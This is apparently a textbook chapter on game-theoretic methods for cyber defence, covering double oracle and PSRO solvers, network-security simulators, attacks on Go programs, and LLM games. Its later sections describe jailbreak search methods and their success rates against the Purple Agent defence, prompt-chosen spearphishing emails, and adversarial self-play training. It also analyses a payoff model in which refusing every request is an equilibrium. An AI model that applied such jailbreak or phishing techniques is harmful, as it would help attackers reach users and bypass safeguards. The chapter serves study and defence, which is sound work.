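Nash Q-learning and Stackelberg solvers are hard to use when a game has too many strategies to list, but most of those strategies may never matter. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, starts with a few strategies for each side and adds others only when they beat the opponent's current strategy.

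### Double oracle on the audit game

Each round of the method has three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both sides can use only the strategies on their current lists.
2. For each side, find the best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, searching all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add each best response to its side's list if it is not already there. If neither side can improve on its current result, stop.

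In the zero-sum audit, resource A is worth 4 to the attacker and resource B is worth 1. Suppose the defender's list starts with "audit A" and the attacker's with "attack A".

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Loss in the small game | Loss if the attacker best-responds | Loss if the defender best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit A | Attack A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Audit A | Attack A, attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
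| 3 | Audit A, audit B | Attack A, attack B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In round 1, the attack always fails, so the attacker's best response is to switch to B. In round 2, the attacker always chooses B, and the defender's best response is to audit B. Both strategy lists are then complete. In the equilibrium of round 3, the defender audits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and neither side can do better.

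The last two columns give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game. The defender's current strategy never loses more than the first, and the attacker's current strategy always gains at least the second. A user who needs only an approximate answer can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

The audit has only two strategies per side, so the method saves no work there. If the network also has 100 minor resources worth 0.5 each, and the defender can still audit only one resource, the full payoff table has 102 × 102 = 10,404 entries. The double oracle method goes through the same three rounds and stops with two strategies on each list, so the largest table it solves has four entries. It stops there because attacking an unguarded minor resource would gain the attacker only 0.5, less than the 0.8 it already gets. In other games the equilibrium uses most of the strategies, and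 the method may end up adding all of them.

### Best responses from reinforcement learning

In the audit, finding the best response only requires comparing a few numbers. In a simulated network, a strategy is a complete policy that maps everything a player has observed to its next action, and there are too many policies to search them all. Policy space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore use reinforcement learning to train a neural network against the opponent's current mixture of strategies. PSRO adds the trained network to the player's list as a new strategy, then simulates games between it and every policy on the opponent's list to fill in the new entries of the payoff table.

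With exact best responses, the double oracle method reaches a Nash equilibrium of any finite two-player game, but with trained policies that only approximate them, it can stop too early. If the attacker did not learn in round 1 of the audit that B was worth attacking, neither side would seem able to improve. The method would then return "always audit A" with an expected loss of 0, although a competent attacker would take 1. In general, if the trained policies come within ε of the best responses, the method can stop when each side could still gain ε. The value of ε is usually unknown, because measuring it would require the exact best response.

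### CyGym and DOAR

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated company network. The defender wants to protect the useful work that the machines run. The attacker scans for machines and exploits their weaknesses. The defender can clean, update, scan or disconnect machines, or restore an earlier state. The game is general-sum because the defender also loses when its own measures interrupt work.

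Each side can act on any group of machines at once, and a network of 20 machines has about a million such groups. The paper's training method, DOAR, avoids scoring them all. For each machine, it uses a critic network to estimate the value of every action, keeps the best few, and picks one of them, favouring higher values. It then combines the picks into one joint action. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that this can miss an attack on two machines that is valuable only if both are hit together.

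The experiments model Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The network consists of Windows servers, including three domain controllers, which manage logins for the rest. At the start, 40 per cent of the active machines are compromised. In a second experiment, the attacker also has a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the defender doesn't know about. The defender knows only how likely the attacker is to have each possible exploit.

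The table shows payoffs against the attacker that DOAR trained. The scheduled defence scans every seven days and resets everything every 30 days.

| Defence | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff with zero-day | Defender's payoff with zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | −14.7 | 612 | −32.4 |
| None | 1,274 | −38.4 | 954 | −108.4 |
| Scheduled | 840 | −442.2 | 780 | −1,500.1 |

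DOAR gives the defender its highest payoff in both experiments, but in the first, the attacker earns slightly more against DOAR than against no defence. The scheduled defence holds the attacker to the lowest payoff but loses far more through disruption. When Lanier and Vorobeychik made useful work more valuable, the defender scanned less often, and when they greatly raised the penalty for defending, it stopped defending. These choices may be sensible given the payoffs, so anyone using such a solver has to set the value of uninterrupted work carefully.

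Each DOAR strategy does best against the other, which Lanier and Vorobeychik take as confirmation that the pair is an approximate equilibrium. This is weak evidence, because an equilibrium requires that no other strategy does better, and the only alternatives tested were random play, inaction and, for the defender, the fixed schedule. The attacker's performance also depends heavily on which defender it trained against. Against the scheduled defence, an attacker choosing actions at random earned 1,044, while the DOAR attacker earned 840.

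### Up to 10,000 devices

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extends DOAR to larger networks. Its system, MetaDOAR, adds a small neural network that scores every device and lets the policy act only on the highest-scoring ones. The number selected grows from one device in a network of ten to four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates to avoid recomputing them when little has changed nearby.

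The table gives the average payoff per device at the end of training. The six baselines are DOAR itself, two general methods for training several agents (IPPO and MAPPO), and three methods that divide the problem into levels or use its structure to guide the search.

| Devices | DOAR | Best of the other five baselines | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
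| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR comes first at every size, but each figure comes from only two training runs. With ten devices, the error margins are about 25 points either way, so the small lead there isn't evidence that MetaDOAR is better. Its ability to keep working at 20,000 devices, where the multi-agent baselines ran out of memory, is a clearer practical result.

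The payoff figures are weak evidence of how good the defence is, because they average the attacker's and the defender's payoffs. A higher average could come from a better defender or a more successful attacker. The paper also describes the game as zero-sum, but the average would then always be zero, and the reported figures are positive. Positive averages are consistent with CyGym's general-sum payoffs.

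Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a bound on what the defender can lose by ignoring most devices. If the best ignored action is never worth more than Δ above the best allowed one, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ). With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this is 100Δ, so if Δ is 0.5, the loss could be as high as 50. The bound assumes that the policy always picks the best allowed action, and it excludes errors from training and from outdated stored estimates. Nobody knows Δ for a real network, since finding it would mean solving the problem without the shortcut.

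### Training against a pool of attackers

A much simpler game makes it easier to see how a defender's results depend on the attackers in its training. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier security game, FlipIt. Two players fight over one resource for 100 steps, and a player earns 1 point for each step in which it holds the resource. It can give up 2 points to seize the resource or 1 to check who holds it, and it doesn't otherwise learn when the opponent has taken over. A player that seized the resource at every step would lose more points than it earned.

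The defender trained for 20,000 games against five scripted attackers. One seizes the resource every four steps, one attacks in bursts, one becomes more likely to act the longer it has waited, and two check before they act. Cadet and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the attacker for each game:

| Defence | Average reward | Lowest reward against any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule | 13.8 | −4.9 |
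| Training against one attacker after another | 23.2 | 9.2 |
| All attackers equally often | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| More weight on attackers where it trails a specialist | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| More weight on attackers that keep it below 50% control | 31.1 | 16.4 |
| More weight on attackers that keep it below 70% control | 27.4 | 9.3 |

A specialist is a defender trained against only one attacker. Specialists averaged 40.0, but choosing the right one requires knowing which attacker it will face.

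Cadet and colleagues emphasise the average reward, which is highest for the 50 per cent version. An attacker who can choose among the five scripts would pick the one that hurts the defender most, and the specialist-gap version does best against that choice. Its lowest reward of 22.2 is also close to the practical limit, since even the specialist for the hardest script earned only 23.7. The 70 per cent version held the resource 81 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the 50 per cent version, but earned less because maintaining control reduces the reward.

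The paper calls the method Flip-PSRO, although it weights the attackers using simple formulas instead of solving for an equilibrium. The five attackers follow fixed scripts. Two of them retake the resource when they find that the defender has taken it, but none learns to exploit the defender's weaknesses. The method can also add trained policies to the pool, which would bring it closer to PSRO. In a further test against unfamiliar attackers, Flip-PSRO earned about 32 on average, and the defender trained against one attacker after another earned 14. These attackers used the same kinds of script with different timings, so the test measures how well the defence copes with small variations.

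### Filling in the payoff table

Much of PSRO's running time goes to measuring payoffs. Each entry in the payoff table requires several simulated games between two policies, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of policies per side. With 14 policies on each side, the table has 196 entries, which require 784 games at four games per entry.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce this cost by simulating only some entries and predicting the rest. Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, goes through the following steps:

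1. Train a small group of neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far, and use them to predict the missing ones. Where their predictions disagree, the payoff is uncertain.
2. Solve many versions of the game with slightly different predictions, to estimate how often each policy appears in an equilibrium.
3. Score each missing entry by multiplying its uncertainty by the estimated equilibrium probabilities of the two policies.
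4. Usually simulate the entry with the highest score, and sometimes pick one at random in case the predictions are badly wrong.

This works because many payoffs can't affect whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In the audit with 100 minor resources, the equilibrium uses only A and B. To check it, an analyst needs the payoff of every attack against "audit A" and "audit B", and of every audit against "attack A" and "attack B". The payoff from auditing one minor resource while the attacker targets another doesn't matter. If *n* is the number of strategies per side and *s* is the number each side uses in equilibrium, the check needs 2*ns* − *s*² of the *n*² entries in the payoff matrix, which is 404 of 10,404 in this example.

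The main experiments use two invented games with 21 strategies per side. In the first, payoffs depend on a hidden quality of each strategy. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among battlefields. Exploitability here is the most either side could gain by switching strategy, as a fraction of the payoff range.

| Method | Simulated games | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
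|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Best earlier method at this budget | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random choice of entries | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Simulating every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method clearly beats the others at the same budget. In the first game, it does about as well as simulating everything, with a third of the computation. It does worse in Blotto, where the equilibrium uses 12 strategies per side and 82 per cent of the entries matter.

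Lanier and colleagues also tested it on three cyber-defence simulators. On CyGym and on a new game that models attacks on networks of language-model agents, it reached the lowest exploitability after simulating just one new entry. On the third, Cyberwheel, nearly all the methods did equally well because the differences between policies were smaller than the noise in the simulations.

The CyGym test had six policies per side and the language-model game had seven, so "exploitability" in these figures means only how much an attacker could gain by switching to another policy already on the list. An attacker trained against the finished defence might gain far more.

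#### What the error bounds cover

The paper claims that its new error bounds improve on the standard one by a factor of four to six. Calculating these tighter bounds requires the true payoffs, according to the results section, although the conclusion says that an analyst can do it without them. A separate certificate doesn't require the true payoffs, but it is much looser. It held in all 48 test runs, but its average values ranged from 0.52 to 0.94 when the true exploitability averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. For a game where 80 of 441 entries matter, certifying an exploitability of 0.25 would take 1,280 simulated games, and certifying 0.05 would take 32,640. By comparison, simulating every entry four times takes 1,764.

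Low exploitability also guarantees less in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum one. In the general-sum audit, the Nash equilibrium has zero exploitability, but the attacker can always choose B without lowering its own payoff, which raises the defender's loss from 0.8 to 3.2.

### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

For a defence in a zero-sum game, exploitability is the loss to the worst possible attacker minus the value of the game. In a large simulator, researchers have to replace the worst possible attacker with the best one they can train. The trained attacker can't do more damage than the worst one, so the measured figure can only be too low:

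loss to the trained attacker − value of the game ≤ true exploitability

The error can be large. Suppose a defender audits A and B equally often, and the attacker learns in training only how to attack B. The measured loss is 0.5, which is less than the 0.8 that the best possible defence would lose. The defender would lose 2 to an attacker who learned to attack A. The true exploitability is therefore 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, whereas the measured exploitability is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

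In large games the value is also unknown, so researchers often add up what each side's newly trained policy gains against the other's current strategy. This sum is too low whenever either training run fails to find a best response.

PSRO can also miss weaknesses when it uses the same training method to build the defence and to test it. If the method never finds a certain kind of attack, the defender never learns to stop it and the test doesn't reveal the weakness. Team-PSRO's heavy losses to teams trained by other methods fit this pattern.

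Testing a defence against several kinds of attacker helps, because the most damaging one gives the tightest bound. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer et al., 2025) extends the double oracle method in this way, using several training methods to produce responses for each side. The result is still a lower bound, because all of the methods may miss the same attack.

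### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of a hidden weakness comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker solely to beat it. Their first successful attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It relied on a computer scoring rule that human players don't normally use, and critics doubted that it revealed a real weakness.

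A second attack did not depend on that rule. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. In the 2023 version of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it, and it wins only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly.

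The attack also worked against other strong Go programs that it had not been trained against. People could learn it too. In early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. For each one, they trained a new attacker against the finished program:

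| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built examples of the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different neural-network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against earlier attacks, so testing them only on those attacks would have made them look successful. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same encirclement, which the programs had learned to handle only in particular examples.

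The second defence closely resembles the double oracle method, since attacker and defender repeatedly train against each other, but it produces a single improved program instead of an equilibrium mixture over everything found so far. Nine rounds were not enough in Go, where both players see the whole board and the rules never change. A network defender sees much less and faces a wider range of possible attacks. However, a network defender can often limit the damage after a mistake, whereas a single losing line in Go means total defeat.

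### Comparison with Nash Q-networks

The Nash Q-Network and PSRO both solve payoff matrices. In the Nash Q-Network, each row represents a single defender action and each column a single attacker action, while in PSRO each row or column represents a complete trained policy.

| | Nash Q-Network | PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices to solve | One for each sampled pair of observations | One per round |
| Main cost | Learning a payoff for every pair of actions | Training new policies and simulating them against the old ones |
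| Result | One policy per side | A list of policies per side, with a probability for each |
| Guarantee if every calculation is exact | None proved for its update rule | A Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game |
| Guarantee with trained networks | None | An equilibrium up to the error in the best responses, which is usually unknown |

PSRO scales better with the number of actions because its matrix grows only when it adds a policy, but it requires repeated training. MetaDOAR's experiments ran for 10 to 15 rounds, which means 20 to 30 training runs if each side adds one policy per round, whereas the Nash Q-Network trains both sides in a single run. To use PSRO's result, the defender also has to store several policies, draw one before play begins and keep to it.

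PSRO also handles hidden information better. In the earlier example, where resource A is worth 4 on days when it contains a hidden password and 1 on other days, the Nash Q-Network's method leads to an average loss of 1.025. The double oracle method compares complete plans instead:

| Attacker's plan | Average loss if the defender audits A | Average loss if the defender audits B |
|---|---|---|
| A on password days, B on other days | 0.5 | 2 |
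| Always B | 1 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 2.5 |
| B on password days, A on other days | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages already take into account that the defender can't tell the days apart. The method therefore finds the best defence, auditing A with probability 0.8, which limits the average loss to 0.8.

The published experiments don't show which approach produces the stronger cyber defence, because the Nash Q-Network's disappointing scores come from CAGE Challenge 2, while DOAR and MetaDOAR were scored using CyGym, which has different payoffs. A fair comparison would put both kinds of defence in the same simulator, freeze them, and train new attackers against each, using more than one training method and the same amount of computation.

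## Language-model agents as attackers and defenders

In CAGE Challenge 2 the defender chooses from 145 actions, but when both sides are language models, an action is a piece of text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) can write about 10^470 different 100-token messages. Most are gibberish, but no solver could list even the meaningful ones. The double oracle method avoids listing every action, but it needs each side's best response. Nobody can search every message for the most damaging one, so any measured worst case is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

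The payoffs are also harder to establish. A network simulator records whether the attacker has taken over a server, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. If that model misses one kind of harmful reply, an attacker trained on its verdicts gets no reward for finding prompts that produce it, and the defender is never trained against them.

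A language model can also play the same game differently when its instructions change. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) argues that full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs are increasingly unrealistic assumptions in cybersecurity, and that games between language-model agents could replace them with assumptions closer to how such agents reason.

### LLM-Stackelberg games

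Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, makes the instructions part of the game. The players choose prompts for their models, and the models produce the moves. In the paper's main example the attacker leads and the defender follows, the reverse of the patrol games:

1. The attacker has private information I_A and chooses a prompt *x*.
2. Its model writes a message *m* with probability γ_A(*m* | I_A, *x*).
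3. The defender reads *m*, combines it with its own private information I_D, and chooses a prompt *y*.
4. Its model picks an action *d* with probability γ_D(*d* | *m*, I_D, *y*).
5. The attacker receives *u*_A(*m*, *d*) and the defender receives *u*_D(*m*, *d*).

The models stay fixed. A player can only choose a prompt that makes a particular message or action more likely, rather than picking the message or action directly.

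A reasoning equilibrium is a pair of prompts, *x*\* and *y*\*, that meets two conditions:

- *y*\* maximises the average of *u*_D(*m*, *d*) for every message *m*.
- *x*\* maximises the average of *u*_A(*m*, *d*), given that the defender uses *y*\*.

The corresponding behavioural equilibrium consists of the probabilities that these prompts produce:

σ_A\*(*m*) = γ_A(*m* | I_A, *x*\*) and σ_D\*(*d* | *m*) = γ_D(*d* | *m*, I_D, *y*\*)

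The reasoning equilibrium describes how the players set up their models, and the behavioural equilibrium describes what an observer would see the models do.

In equilibrium, the defender's prompt only has to be the best one available. If the three available prompts lead its model to click on a malicious link 40, 30 and 27 per cent of the time, the equilibrium uses the third. Never clicking would be better, and a classical best response would rule out clicking.

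Zhu also claims that all of the defender's best prompts lead to the same behaviour. This is true for two actions with different payoffs, but it can fail with three. If the actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the defender, a prompt that always produces the middle one has the same average payoff as a prompt that produces each of the other two half the time. The attacker may do much better against one of these prompts than the other, and the definition has no rule for breaking the tie.

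#### When the attacker has to guess

To find *x*\*, the attacker must know how the defender's model will respond. The paper's other solution, the conjectural reasoning equilibrium, drops this requirement. The attacker has a family of possible models of the defender, each labelled by a parameter ξ, and μ_ξ(*d* | *m*) is the probability that such a model assigns to action *d* after message *m*. The equilibrium is a pair (*x*\*, ξ\*):

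- *x*\* maximises the average of *u*_A(*m*, *d*) when *d* follows μ_ξ\*(*d* | *m*).
- ξ\* minimises the average of KL(μ_ξ(· | *m*) ‖ σ_D\*(· | *m*)) over the messages that *x*\* produces.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The attacker plays its best response to its model of the defender, and no other model in the family fits the defender's actual replies better. If the defender clicks 27 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.119 and one that predicts 30 per cent has a divergence of 0.002, so the attacker keeps the second.

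The fit is tested only on messages that the attacker sends, so a wrong belief about other messages can persist. Suppose the defender clicks on 30 per cent of formal messages and 50 per cent of urgent ones, but the attacker believes it clicks on only 10 per cent of urgent ones. The attacker sends only formal messages, and the results match its prediction exactly. Both conditions hold, although switching to urgent messages would raise its success rate from 30 to 50 per cent. A defender who moves first has the same problem, because it can check its beliefs about the attacker only against the attacks that its current defence attracts.

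#### The spearphishing case study

Spearphishing is fraud by a message tailored to one person. In the paper's case study, the attacker's model writes an email that appears to come from a research funder, and the recipient's model decides whether to click the link or ignore it. To keep the choice of prompts manageable, the attacker fills in a template with slots for tone, claimed sender, requested action and reason. The values the paper lists for these slots give 36 combinations.

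The case study ends with an attack success rate of 25.4 per cent. Zhu gets this figure by multiplying two assumed probabilities: a 94 per cent chance that the best prompt produces one particular email, and a 27 per cent chance that a cautious recipient clicks on it. The figure leaves out the other 6 per cent of emails, which could raise the total to as much as 31.4 per cent.

The paper names no model and reports no trials. The example therefore shows how to write an email exchange as a game, but not whether models behave as the equilibrium predicts, or whether a prompt chosen this way works better than an ordinary one. It also assigns no numbers to the recipient's payoffs, although the right decision depends on them and on the share of such emails that are genuine. If clicking on a genuine email is worth 1 to the recipient, clicking on a malicious one is worth −20 and ignoring either is worth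 0, the recipient should click only when the email is more than 95 per cent likely to be genuine.

### Jailbreaking as a game tree

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce output its safety training is meant to prevent. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model a jailbreak attempt as a tree of moves. The attacker opens with a prompt. The defender accepts, rejects or redirects it, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. This time the defender leads. Each conversation ends safely, with a block or with a jailbreak. The game is zero-sum, since a jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and the other endings give both sides 0.

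The model calculates values from the end of the tree backwards, a method called backward induction. Each finished conversation already has a payoff. For any earlier history *h*, the defender's value is:

V(*h*) = max over replies *r* of [min over next prompts *b* of V(*h*, *r*, *b*)]

The minimum appears because the attacker chooses the follow-up that is worst for the defender. The resulting strategies form a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, so they are optimal from every point in the tree, including points that play never reaches.

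In Han and Zhu's example, an attacker sends a disguised harmful request. The defender gets −1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it. The defender can also redirect the attacker to a safer subject, but the attacker then sends a milder follow-up, which the defender can again accept for −1 or reject for 0. Han and Zhu warn that redirection can lead to a delayed jailbreak. Under backward induction, however, the defender rejects the follow-up, so redirecting is also worth 0. Redirecting is worse than rejecting only if the defender sometimes accepts the follow-up. If the chance of that were 20 per cent, redirecting would be worth −0.2.

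A more serious flaw is that the payoffs include no penalty for turning away legitimate users. The defender can always reject a request, and doing so always gives it 0, its highest possible payoff, so refusing every request is an equilibrium strategy.

The model also assumes perfect information, so both sides see every earlier move. This is reasonable for the text of a single conversation, although an attacker could spread a task over several accounts. The defender still doesn't see what the user intends. A safety researcher and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words, which puts them in one information state and forces the defender to choose one policy for both. The defender would then have to account for the loss from wrongly refusing the researcher, and could no longer solve each branch as if it knew who was asking.

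#### A weaker equilibrium for a tree nobody can complete

No one can build the whole tree, so Han and Zhu define a condition that applies to a small part of it. Let *v* be 1 if the current conversation has ended in a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't, and let *v̄* be the average success rate of similar prompts that the attacker might try instead. The defence is in a local ε-equilibrium if *v* is 0 and:

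*v̄* ≤ *v* + ε

A model can block one prompt while many nearby prompts still succeed as attacks. In that case *v̄* is high and the condition holds only for a large ε, which the paper calls fragile safety. A robust defence needs a small ε.

The condition is weaker than its name suggests, because an equilibrium normally limits what a player can gain from its best deviation, while this condition limits only the average gain. If one of 100 similar prompts works, *v̄* is 0.01 and the defence passes with ε = 0.01, but an attacker who finds that prompt still gets the full payoff of 1.

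#### The Purple Agent

The defence built on this model is called the Purple Agent, because it combines the attacker's (red) and defender's (blue) points of view. It handles each new prompt as follows:

1. It compares the prompt with a memory of dangerous ones and blocks it if it is too similar to any of them. The threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means that two prompts point in exactly the same direction in the numerical space used to compare meanings.
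2. If the prompt gets past this check and produces a jailbreak, the agent adds it to the memory.
3. If the model answers safely or redirects, the agent simulates several follow-ups that an attacker might try next, tests them on the model, and adds those that succeed to the memory.

The second step is ordinary reactive patching. The third applies the game-theoretic idea by looking for the attacker's next move in advance.

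Han and Zhu tested the agent against an automated search that varies earlier prompts, and against a stronger version that concentrates on lines of attack that have already succeeded. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks over five runs on the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Rounds | Basic search, no defence | Basic search, Purple Agent | Stronger search, no defence | Stronger search, Purple Agent |
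|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The agent prevents about three quarters of jailbreaks by the basic search, however long the attack lasts, but its benefit against the stronger search falls from 71 per cent at 50 rounds to 50 per cent at 200. The same weakness appears in the other models tested. The next table shows how much the agent reduced jailbreaks in 100 rounds.

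| Model | Reduction, basic search | Reduction, stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen-Plus | 75% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29% | 20% |

The 20 per cent reduction for Llama, from 33.8 jailbreaks to 27.2, is small compared with the variation between runs and could be due to chance.

The paper cites a plot as confirmation of a robust local equilibrium. In the plot, successful prompts form dense clusters without the defence and scattered points with it. But points also look more scattered when there are fewer of them, and the paper reports no values of *v̄*. With the stronger search, one prompt in five still succeeded over 200 rounds.

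Han and Zhu also argue that the defence is precise because it blocks few prompts. In the 50-round test against the stronger search, it blocked about two prompts per run while jailbreaks fell by 12. One block can prevent several jailbreaks, because the search doesn't continue from a blocked prompt, but Han and Zhu don't measure how much of the fall this explains. Every prompt in these runs came from the attacker, so the results don't show how often the agent would block ordinary users' prompts.

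### Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Self-play changes the language model itself, whereas the Purple Agent only filters what reaches it. An attacker model writes prompts, a defender model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that elicit harmful answers, and the defender more likely to answer safely. In 2024, Rui Zheng and colleagues described alignment, the training of a model to behave as its designers intend, as a two-player game of this kind.

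An attacker that trains against a frozen model can settle on one successful trick and repeat it. If the defender keeps learning, that trick stops working and the attacker has to find another. Google DeepMind researcher Jaques (2025) reports in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that self-play therefore produces a wider variety of attacks. The method reduced harmful outputs by 95 per cent, while refusal rates rose by 5 per cent.

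#### What the equilibrium guarantees

Jaques also claims that a Nash equilibrium would give the defender a theoretical guarantee against any adversarial prompt. This follows if the defender loses 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. The defender can always refuse, so its loss in equilibrium must be 0. It must also answer every prompt safely, because if any prompt could draw a harmful answer, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt and the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

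Each step of the argument depends on a condition that is hard to meet in practice. The attacker must be able to choose any prompt, including those its model would hardly ever write. The judge must recognise every harmful answer. Training must reach an equilibrium, but two learners that adjust their strategies in small steps can circle one forever without reaching it. If the judge scored the outputs correctly, the 5 per cent that were still harmful show that the trained defender hadn't reached the equilibrium described in the argument.

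A persistent attacker can also still have a good chance of success after a large average reduction in harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 in every 100 attack prompts. A 95 per cent reduction brings this down to 1 in 100. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts then has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The guarantee disappears when the payoffs include a penalty for refusing legitimate requests. Suppose 100 requests look identical to the defender and five come from attackers. Each harmful answer carries a penalty of 10, and each wrongly refused request carries a penalty of 1. Answering every request gives a total penalty of 50 and refusing every request gives 95, so the best defence lets every attack through. The result is still an equilibrium, but it guarantees only the best trade-off under those penalties. A designer who wants fewer harmful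 answers has to raise the penalty for them or find a way to tell the requests apart.

#### A test with both costs

In *Beyond Local vs. External*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026) build such a trade-off into training. They study an organisation that wants help from a powerful cloud model without revealing what it is working on. A small model on the organisation's own computers breaks each sensitive question into several general ones, sends only those to the cloud, and combines the answers. The attacker is another language model that sees the general questions and tries to reconstruct the original one.

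The defender's reward for a set of questions *S*, drawn from an original question *q*, is:

R(*q*, *S*) = α · Quality − β · Leakage

Quality measures how closely the final answer resembles a reference answer, and leakage measures how closely the attacker's reconstruction resembles *q*. The weights α and β set how much each matters. In every round, the defender proposes several sets of questions. The attacker trains on these sets before scoring them, so the defender trains against an attacker that has just adapted to its latest questions. The defender then learns to prefer the set with the highest reward to the one with the lowest.

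The table shows results on 2,575 biomedical test questions. Pair 1 uses Qwen2.5-3B as the local model and Qwen-Turbo in the cloud, and pair 2 uses Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini. Quality measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer, and leakage is the percentage of attacks that succeed with one guess. Of the earlier methods, the table includes only the one with the lowest leakage.

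| Method | Quality, pair 1 | Leakage, pair 1 | Quality, pair 2 | Leakage, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 12.6 | – | 11.6 | – |
| Earlier method | 13.7 | 19.3 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Adversarial training | 16.4 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Original question sent to the cloud | 19.2 | – | 16.3 | – |

For both pairs, the new method clearly improves quality, recovering 58 per cent of what the organisation would lose by using only its local model. Leakage falls by less than one percentage point, or about 24 questions for pair 1 and 22 for pair 2. Yao and colleagues call this reduction significant, but chance could easily produce it if the two methods' results were independent samples.

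#### Attackers from outside training

A defender trained against one attacker model may have learned to counter only that model's behaviour, so a fair test needs a newly trained attacker, as with the Go programs.

The Purple Agent's results are some evidence of the same problem. The agent predicts attacks with the kind of search that the test attacker uses, which should make its task easier than facing a person or an unfamiliar program, but the stronger version of that search still reduced the agent's benefit on all four models. The 95 per cent reduction that Jaques reports would be better evidence of how the defender handles unfamiliar attackers if it came with the success rate of an attacker trained against the finished defender.

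### Does a language model play its best response?

An attacker's mistakes matter most when the defender commits to a strategy in a general-sum game, because the commitment depends on predicting the attacker's reply. In the earlier U/D game, a near-even mix of U and D gives the defender about 3.5 if the attacker plays its best response, R, and about 1.5 if it plays L.

Suppose the attacker is a language model that picks its best response with probability *c* and the other action the rest of the time. If the defender plays the near-even mix, its average payoff is about 1.5 + 2*c*. If the defender always plays U, the attacker's best response is L, and the defender's average payoff is 4 − 2*c*. The mix is better only if *c* is above 0.625.

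| Chance of a best response | Near-even mix | Always U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.625 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If changing the prompt lowers the same model's *c* from 0.9 to 0.5, the defender's better strategy changes even though the payoffs stay the same. A defender who knows which model it faces therefore still lacks some of the information a Stackelberg solver needs.

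*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) raises a problem for online marketplaces where language-model agents act as sellers. A platform can set penalties that would make honesty the best choice for a rational seller, but a seller that responds to its prompt rather than to the penalties may not change its behaviour. The platform also sees only noisy and biased complaints, so it can't easily tell whether the penalties are working.

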